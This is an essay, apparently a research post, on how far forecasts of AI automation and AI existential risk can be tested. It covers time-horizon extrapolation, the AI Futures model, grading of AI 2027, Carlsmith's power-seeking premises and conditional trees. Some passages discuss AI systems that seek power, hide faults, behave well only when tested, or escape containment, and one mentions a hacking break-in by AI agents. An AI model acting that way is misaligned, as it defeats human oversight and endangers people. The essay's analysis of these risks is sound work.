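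Extending a trend is a respectable method, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it. But to forecast a date for automation, a forecaster also has to decide what horizon is long enough. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that AI research might speed up substantially once AI can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo put the 80% horizon AI would need to take over all of a company's coding at three years, then cut it to one year in early 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings longer than one year, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the change brings the date forward by about six months.

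The table shows how many months it would take to go from the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours to each of four possible thresholds. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 10% figure is only illustrative.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months, then 10% faster each time |
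|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | 40 | 23 | 18 |
| One working year | 9.3 | 65 | 37 | 25 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | 76 | 44 | 27 |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | 112 | 64 | 33 |

The table includes a 100-year threshold because Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't know whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. If the doubling time stays at four months, reaching 100 years would take over three years longer than reaching one month.

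The choice of threshold matters much less in the last column, because the doublings get so short that an infinite number of them fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The AI Futures Project expects something like an infinite horizon because, if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, there will be no length at which it starts to fail. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with steady growth and kept his other settings, his date for automated coding became five years later, 2034. A steady four-month doubling gave 2030. It isn't yet clear from the measurements which curve is right. Growth did speed up after 2024, but Kokotajlo thought the more likely cause was a burst of spending on one kind of training, and companies can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

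Forecasters can also agree about the trend but disagree about its importance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone may expect the same test results as others but expect human-level AI later, because she thinks test results are a poor guide to it.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project has built a larger model to include what simple extrapolation leaves out. Its inputs include projections of computing power and research staff, METR's horizons, and estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the calculation into three stages:

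1. AI gets better at coding until it reaches the "automated coder" milestone, at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI does all the research on improving AI. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

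The project runs the calculation many times with different settings and gets a range of dates for milestones up to superintelligence. In some runs, AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives. The project admits that only some of the settings are based on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". The forecasters also adjust the results. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model put automated coding in late 2030, but he gave mid-2032 as his own median, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

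An earlier version of the model accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the group published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Critics who examined the model and its code objected that its basic assumptions, such as a rapid acceleration driven by software alone, determined the result before anyone chose the settings. They also worried that readers might be persuaded by pages of numbers they had no way to dispute. One author shared the worry about readers, but replied to the first objection that many simulations contained no such acceleration, that superintelligence arrived after 2100 in at least a tenth of them, and that critics could enter their own settings.

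Changing the model's settings doesn't help if its structure is wrong, and part of the old version's structure was wrong. It implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely, even though discoveries tend to get harder. The modellers hadn't realised they were assuming this. A bug in the code also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. Correcting these and other problems made the typical date for full coding automation about three to five years later. In one comparison, the date moved by five years. The project attributes roughly two of those years to a smaller effect from AI doing research, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to the need for computing power to run experiments, and one to updated settings.

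The project's authors report that remodelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Like the designers of Castle Bravo, they had left out something important. The bomb test revealed the designers' mistake in seconds, but the authors had to find theirs by going back over the model, and nobody can be sure that they found every mistake.

New evidence mattered more in the following three months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's revised measurements and new models that had stayed on the fast trend, as well as Kokotajlo's lower threshold.

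### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many specific predictions that can be compared with what happened. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his coauthors accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail, and that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They therefore ask how fast the world is moving compared with the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the quantitative predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

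That figure depends on how the authors combined the scores. They averaged within categories first so that the predictions about computing power, 7 of the 15, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. For METR's 80% horizon, progress was slightly ahead of the model's actual prediction, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. It was well behind the originally published graph, which mistakenly showed a faster prediction, at 0.66 times the pace shown there.

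People can disagree about how well a forecast did even when they judge it by a single test. The scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Its authors count the best score by then as 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain, and call progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) uses a score of 82% from the end of September and calls the forecast "remarkably close". Both descriptions are fair, because AI came close to the predicted score but did so late. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

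AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raises the overall pace to 70–90%. It judges that the scenario was right to place coding automation in early 2026, but grades the account of mid-2026 as more of a miss. In the scenario, China had by then merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority, and the update reports no sign of this.

If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, they calculate, automated coding will arrive in mid-2027. This assumes that events will follow the scenario's course, only more slowly. Accurate predictions about revenue and test scores in 2025 are some reason to trust the scenario about 2027, but they don't test whether AI research will accelerate once AI does the coding, because the 2025 results could have been much the same even if that acceleration never comes.

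### Replacing the horizon with other measures

The same update concedes that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. Its authors now prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and automated coding at an uplift of 20. That requires

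log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings,

or about 21 months.

The threshold is less mysterious than before, but the starting point is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which may well be an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 puts automated coding within 13 months, while 1.04, which he treats as roughly the minimum, puts it 44 months away. Poor data on uplift has misled AI Futures Project before. *AI 2027* overestimated uplift, and the project explains that METR's first trial hadn't come out when it published. In that trial, open-source developers took longer over tasks when allowed to use AI.

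The project also forecasts automated coding from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that the forecasts from horizons, uplift and revenue gave basically the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. But he chose the settings for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three people working independently. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing settings. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own numbers for uplift.

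The forecasts now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This condition clarifies the question but makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments or companies slow AI down and nobody has automated coding by 2030, we may not be able to tell whether the model was wrong.

### Which parts meet feedback?

| Part of the model | Feedback so far | What is still judgment |
|---|---|---|
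| Computing power, prices and spending | yearly figures, though companies keep the size of training runs secret | when growth will slow |
| Improvement in algorithms | estimates that vary about tenfold between easy and hard tasks | which tasks resemble transformative AI |
| Time horizons | new measurements, reliable up to about 16 hours | the shape of the curve beyond that |
| Coding uplift | a few trials and staff surveys, which disagree | how to weigh them |
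| Threshold for automation | none until AI reaches it | nearly everything |
| Acceleration after automation | early signs of AI speeding up research | whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves |

People who forecast the inputs near the top of the table get some practice and feedback. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions in January 2026 about AI's software skills that year and found them "much too conservative" with about ten months still to go, so she can make better ones next time. Nobody can practise forecasting the bottom two rows, because AI will cross the threshold for automating coding only once.

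Good estimates for those rows wouldn't be necessary if every plausible value gave the same answer, as it did for the burning atmosphere. Some claims about AI come close to this. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 100 working years, and so pass any lower threshold, before the end of 2031. A forecaster who accepts that rate can't reasonably put automated coding in 2060 just because she prefers a strict threshold. She would have to argue that the trend will break or that horizons measure the wrong thing. But to decide whether to expect automation in 2028 or 2031, she still has to judge which threshold is right. The model also goes only as far as superintelligence. To get from there to Hubinger's 10%, somebody would have to model what such a system does to people, and there is no trend in that to extrapolate.

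## Does splitting the question into parts make it checkable?

The third reply to the objection is decomposition, which means splitting the question into smaller ones. Nobody can practise judging whether AI will permanently take control from humanity, but people do find out the answers to some of the smaller questions it depends on. Decomposition helps only if the smaller questions are easier than the original and people combine the answers correctly.

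### Tobacco, wheat and Argentine immigrants

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested decomposition on quantities that students could estimate and the researchers could look up. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, not the Stuart Armstrong who studied AI predictions.) Some of the 151 students answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The others estimated the population, the percentage who smoked or chewed tobacco, how much each person used in a day, how many cigarettes or cigars make a pound, and the share exported. The researchers then calculated tobacco production from these estimates.

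Each answer's score is the larger of the estimate and the truth divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and if the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. In one group, the median direct estimate for tobacco was off by a factor of 103 and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 2.1. In the other two groups, decomposition cut the error from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students could estimate fairly well without it. Decomposition was significantly better in 9 of the 13 comparisons and slightly worse in one.

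Later results were less favourable. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested ten problems on 280 people. The table gives the average error on the same scale.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made a year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
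| Men's trousers made a year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six answers run into the millions or billions, and decomposition helped with five. It made estimates worse for three of the four smaller answers. For the large numbers, dividing one column by the other gives a median improvement of about four times, though for three of the six the improvement was less than twofold or the estimate got worse. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for large numbers as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but 20 is the median *difference* between the two columns.

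Decomposition should work when the whole is hard to estimate, people know the parts better than the whole, and the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet the last two conditions. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so multiplying the parts only added to the error.

A student who knows nothing about tobacco production still has a rough idea of how many people live in the United States. Some questions about AI also have parts that people know something about, such as the price of computer chips. But nobody knows as much about how likely a misaligned AI system is to defeat human attempts to stop it, so the experiments give little reason to expect that splitting off that question would improve estimates.

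### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one route to catastrophe into six premises. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. For each premise, he gives the probability that it will be true by 2070 if all the earlier ones are:

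1. *It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).* This is his own forecast, based partly on research by colleagues at Open Philanthropy.
2. *People have strong incentives to build them (80%).* Planning and awareness should be useful for many tasks, although collections of specialised programs might do the work instead.
3. *It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).* He expects testing, regulation and fear of liability to stop many bad systems, but some might hide their faults, and some companies might take the risk knowingly.
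4. *Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).* Earlier, smaller accidents might lead people to fix the problem first.
5. *The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).* A trillion dollars is about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from losing control of the world.
6. *This is an existential catastrophe (95%).* It might not be one if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

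Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in his note which premises' probabilities he had changed, but small changes would have been enough. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product.

Twelve reviewers of the argument gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with the middle two at 2% and 3.5%. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes a later project in which superforecasters estimated each premise on their own, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their forecasts in May 2023. The table compares Carlsmith's original estimates with the superforecasters' medians and the estimates of two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

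| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
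| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The product of Kokotajlo's numbers is about two million times Thorstad's, yet they nearly agree on when such systems will be possible and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 750 and premise 5 for a factor of 190. If they had exchanged only their overall estimates, neither could have known which premises to argue about. Decomposition has this advantage even if all the numbers are poor.

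Splitting the question doesn't settle who is right, though. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' arguments and moved only somewhat towards their view. He found that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give various considerations rather than which ones mattered.

Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, which includes a few superforecasters, also discussed the argument section by section over several weekly meetings. In 2022, 11 members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came before the AI systems did. Their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Many members had ties to effective altruism, but the combined estimate was still 14% for the five who hadn't been highly engaged in that movement before joining. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the whole group put the chance of an existential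 catastrophe from AI at 38%. These questions allow more time than Carlsmith's or assume more, so the estimates should be higher than the superforecasters' 1%, but probably not by this much. Two groups of proven forecasters considered the same argument and reached very different conclusions.

### Which premises can evidence reach?

There is already evidence about premises 1 and 2. METR's time horizons and the results of mathematics competitions show how close AI is to the required abilities, and companies' spending shows how much they want systems that can plan and act. Progress since 2021 has made both premises look more likely. Treating them as certain while keeping the rest of Carlsmith's original numbers would roughly double his 5% estimate, because 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

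Premise 3 is that building a safe system is *much* harder than building an unsafe one that people will want to use. Researchers can partly test this before any catastrophe by comparing how hard it is to build systems that rarely seek power with how hard it is to build ones that often do. The power-seeking tendencies that researchers have already found, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, show that developers don't yet prevent such behaviour reliably, but they don't show how much harder it is to build a safe system.

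A system might also behave well only because it knows it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reworks Carlsmith's premises and adds a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether existing systems can tell an artificial exercise from a real request. If they can, their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that they would behave well elsewhere.

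Premise 4 will be testable before premise 5, but only a trillion-dollar disaster would confirm it. Smaller accidents can show whether companies and governments learn from their mistakes. If no such disaster has happened by 2040, that will count somewhat against premise 4, though thirty years will remain.

Nobody can observe that premise 5 is true until the outcome people want to avoid has happened. Before then, the best evidence is whether people manage to contain weaker systems, but a stronger system might escape containment even if the weaker ones didn't. No experiment can test premise 6, because it is about how bad a certain future would be. Carlsmith thinks this is largely a question for philosophy and ethics, which is one reason he didn't defer to the superforecasters' 40%.

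Unfortunately, the premises that people can test soonest don't explain why the superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith. They gave *higher* probabilities than he did to the first three, which together would make their estimate twice his. Their lower numbers for the last three reduce it by a factor of about 49. Suppose that everyone learns that premises 1 to 3 are true and nobody changes the other numbers. Then

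Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 25%
Superforecasters: 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.5%.

The gap between the two estimates would grow from about 5 percentage points to about 24. If researchers instead found that safe systems are easy to build, premise 3 would be false and both estimates would fall nearly to zero, apart from any risk of catastrophe that doesn't depend on that premise. So evidence about the early premises could bring the two sides together if it refuted the argument, but would move them further apart if it confirmed those premises.

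### Multiplying six uncertain numbers

Suppose that each of Carlsmith's numbers is 25% higher than it should be. The right ones are then 52%, 64%, 32%, 52%, 32% and 76%, which look about as reasonable as the originals. But their product is only 1.3%, so the original answer is too high by a factor of

1.25⁶ ≈ 3.8.

Unrelated errors partly cancel. If each of the six numbers is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.25^√6 ≈ 1.7. But somebody who is generally gloomy about technology will probably err upwards on several premises at once. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* points out that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to errors that go together. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between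 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The premises themselves may also be connected. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will handle AI competently. If they do, a trillion-dollar disaster has a 20% chance, and a disaster that happens has a 20% chance of growing into disempowerment. If they don't, both chances are 80%. Each step then looks like a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%. The right answer is

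0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 34%.

The mistake is to leave the probability of the second step, disempowerment, at 50% after supposing that the first step, a disaster, has happened. A disaster would be a sign that governments were handling AI badly, which raises the chance of disempowerment to 68%. Carlsmith's formula is correct because it uses the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, but he warns that people may find it hard to imagine those earlier premises being true.

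Splitting a question into many steps can also make the estimate too low, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Many people are reluctant to say that anything is more than 90% likely. If they give 90% to each of six claims that are certain, the product is 53%, and with ten claims it is 35%. A writer could therefore make almost any conclusion look doubtful by dividing it into enough steps. Kokotajlo had this worry, and his overall estimate was 65%, although the probabilities he gave his premises multiplied to 44%.

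The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was also about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent, because the median of each person's product can differ from the product of the medians. For example, one person might give two premises probabilities of 80% and 10%, a second 10% and 80%, and a third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, and the median of those is 8%.

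This bias may make the estimated risk too low or too high, depending on whether the forecaster breaks up only catastrophe or only survival into steps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that it is *survival* that needs many things to go right. If humanity must get six things right and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the estimated chance of survival is only 26%.

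Carlsmith checked for such effects by rewriting his argument with three premises, to which he assigned 65%, 35% and 20%, and then as a case for things going well. Both versions again gave about 5% for catastrophe. He didn't think this was much protection, because he was already used to thinking in his original six premises. A better test would randomly assign people who had never seen the argument to read either the three-premise or the six-premise version, and compare their answers.

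Finally, the list leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Somebody might release a power-seeking system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. A system without all three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, or in which misaligned systems do terrible harm without seeking power. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, gave 30% for the route through the six premises but 35–40% for all existential catastrophes involving AI.

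These problems don't make a single overall guess better, because someone who simply says 5% may be making the same mistakes without showing where. Carlsmith points out that some conclusions require many things to be true, and a person who never lists them can easily forget one.

### Questions chosen to change minds

Carlsmith chose his premises to set out an argument, not because people could check them soon. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, instead asked people which events before 2100 would most change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by then. A conditional tree puts such events in order and shows how each would raise or lower the final probability.

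The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria for settling each one. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, their bank accounts or the internet. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used their answers, and rankings by people who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list for closer study.

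They measured a question's value by how much its answer should change a person's forecast on average. Let *q* be somebody's current probability of extinction and *c* the event in question. If a forecast moves from *q* to *p*, the size of the change is

*D*(*p*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The value of the question is the average change over both possible answers:

P(*c*) × *D*(probability if *c* happens) + P(not *c*) × *D*(probability if it doesn't).

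Dividing this value by the maximum for any question, −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer should remove. One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and gave the voting and banking question only a 0.5% chance of a yes. But a yes would have raised the extinction estimate to 10%, and a no would have lowered it to about 0.05%. The question's value is about 0.0020 out of a possible 0.0079, or 25%.

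That was the top-rated question for 2030, with an average of 3.6% among the superforecasters. Without this one person, the average would have been about 0.5%. Questions from the interviews that are due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison involved only seven or eight people. If we replace the top question's score with the other seven people's average, the questions from the interviews are still about six times as informative. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the websites weren't trying to find questions of this kind. The websites' questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored close to zero.

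The ninefold difference is between two small numbers. Of the questions from the interviews, those due by 2030 would each remove, on average, a little over 1% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. For the worried experts, the average was 0.6%, against 5.9% for questions due between 2050 and 2070. The most informative question for them, which would remove almost 15%, is whether there will still be no AI system by 2070 that is both generally capable and reliably aligned with human aims, and that answer could come too late to help.

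The two groups would also draw opposite conclusions from that answer. If there is no such system by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction by half on average, presumably because they expect capable systems to exist without being safe. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of such a system as a sign that there would be no general AI of any kind. A clearer question might ask what would follow if capable AI existed and nobody had made it safe.

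The scores measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, and those expectations may be wrong. When seven of the superforecasters later worked through combinations of four events, their average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two people accounted for the increase, and one of them went from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been responding to news in the months between or to the exercise itself. If thinking through scenarios can change a forecast that much, the forecasters' predictions of their own reactions are probably unreliable too.

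The earliest deadlines are in 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether forecasters change their minds in the way they said they would. Some events could settle a question sooner. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable an AI system that cost more than $5 million after it seeks power. Hacking is among the behaviours that count, so the break-in by OpenAI's agents fits part of that description, but hacking alone isn't enough for a yes. The superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 38%, and a yes would have multiplied their estimates of extinction by 2.4 on average. Someone who began at 0.25% would have moved to 0.6%, still far below the experts' average of 17%.

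## What follows for belief and policy if nobody is skilled?

If the first three steps of the objection are right and nobody is skilled at judging transformative AI, then the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12% chance of catastrophe rests on no more practice than Hubinger's estimate of 10%.

In one online discussion, a critic of AI forecasting put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years at well under 0.05%. The critic called this a subjective guess with little meaning, offered only because others in the discussion seemed to expect a number. Somebody replied that a person who thinks nobody can predict technology that far ahead shouldn't be so sure that AGI is far away. The critic could consistently have said only that people who are confident AGI is near have no basis for their confidence.

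Very low probabilities need support too. A person who starts from even odds needs evidence that favours safety by 9 to 1 to reach a 10% chance of catastrophe. To reach 0.12%, she needs evidence of about 99.88/0.12 ≈ 832 to 1. Sceptics would say, reasonably, that nobody should start from even odds, but then their low probability comes mostly from their starting point, and they have to defend it.

### Who has to prove what?

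One defence is that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the extraordinary claim, like the forecaster in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* who announces an alien landing without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the burden is heavier for people who give high estimates of existential risk from AI, because such estimates are used to argue for laws that restrict freedom. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if people used them to argue for such laws.

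This is a rule about what governments may do, and it doesn't settle what anyone should believe. When a jury acquits a man because the prosecution hasn't proved its case, some of the jurors may still think he is 40% likely to be guilty, so the verdict doesn't mean the probability is 0.12%. The law also doesn't always put the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions. Regulators can make the manufacturer of a medical device show that the device is safe before selling it, even if it has never hurt anybody.

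The alien example is convincing partly because we already have reasons to think a landing unlikely. Nobody has detected any aliens, whereas several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people. The claim that such AI would kill everyone may still be extraordinary. But calling it extraordinary means that it was improbable before anybody looked at the arguments, and sceptics need a reason to think that too.

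Humanity has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which is good evidence that volcanoes and other old dangers seldom wipe out a species like ours. Some argue from this that any estimate of extinction risk should start from zero, but the record is poor evidence about machines more capable than people, because none existed in that time.

### Past technologies as a default

A better defence is that past technologies provide a sensible default. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. New AI methods matter only once companies have turned them into products and people have changed how they work, and both take time. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their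 factories around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. They think this caution also protects people from losing control of AI. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

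Nobody has practised forecasting how AI spreads through an economy, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account of it is an unpractised judgment too. They present it as a worldview and as the "median outcome", without stating probabilities. But a median is a claim about probability, and it leaves the probability of extreme outcomes mostly open. A reader could accept their whole account as the median outcome and still think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

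*AI as Normal Technology* also relies on the inference that because AI's effects will arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes this inference. Farming, for example, spread over thousands of years but wasn't a continuation of hunting. Slow adoption also doesn't limit every kind of harm. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to change their habits. They were answering an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asks whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI is changing jobs slowly but considers its dangers abnormal, because even developers don't know which abilities will emerge.

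The default also fails if something breaks the pattern. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and this to make most arguments about its limits irrelevant. Thompson notes that American growth has been average and unemployment below 5%, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But ordinary economic figures are not yet much evidence of who is right, because the two camps found, when they wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) together, that they expected much the same of the next few years.

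Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction could be hard to score. For example, if an AI system raised more money for charity than human fundraisers, they could reply that people often give to charity willingly.

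"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show this. It compares this risk to that of asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements all but ruled out an impact. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because 2% was the right figure to act on until those measurements came in, and because the astronomers knew which measurements to make.

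### Looking for an average to trust

Someone who accepts the objection but rejects this default could suspend judgment, hold a wide range of probabilities, or average other people's forecasts. Suspending judgment does little harm when there is nothing to decide. But a minister who has to sign or veto a bill can't suspend judgment, because a veto has consequences too.

Averaging forecasts appeals to people who distrust their own judgment. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Dickens (2025) writes that he usually believes the predictions on forecasting sites and wanted to do the same for threats to humanity's survival, but found no combined forecast that looked reliable. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100. Other questions on the site implied a chance of about 12% that more than 95% of humanity would die, or about 4%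 if the answers were combined differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%, even though that is only one way it could happen.

The Metaculus figures are easier to reconcile than the survey's. A reader pointed out that losing 95% of humanity isn't the same as losing everybody. Later that month, the site's figures were 3.5% for the first outcome and 0.5% for the second, which are consistent if one such collapse in seven kills everyone. But the survey answers gave a narrower outcome a higher probability than the broader outcome that includes it, which is impossible and suggests that the researchers were responding to the wording.

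Dickens decided to trust his own estimates instead, including a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, though he describes these numbers as poorly thought out. If nobody is skilled, relying on his own estimates is no improvement. He also suspects that people who give very low estimates of catastrophe don't understand the problem of aligning AI. Sempere replied that they might just disagree with how Dickens frames the problem.

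Even people who agree on which forecasts to include have to choose how to average them. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Another common method multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.017, or a probability of about 1.7%.

Neither method removes a mistake that most of the forecasters share, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

### When a wide range settles a choice

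A range of 0.1% to 10% looks too wide to be useful, but a decision may depend only on whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a government would count a catastrophe as a loss of $20 trillion. A measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is higher than

cost / (share of the risk removed × $20 trillion).

The measures and numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it above | Verdict for 0.1–10% |
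|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and inspectors | $0.5 billion | 5% | 0.05% | yes |
| Licences for the largest systems | $120 billion | 20% | 3% | unclear |
| A long halt in one country | $1 trillion | 25% | 20% | no |

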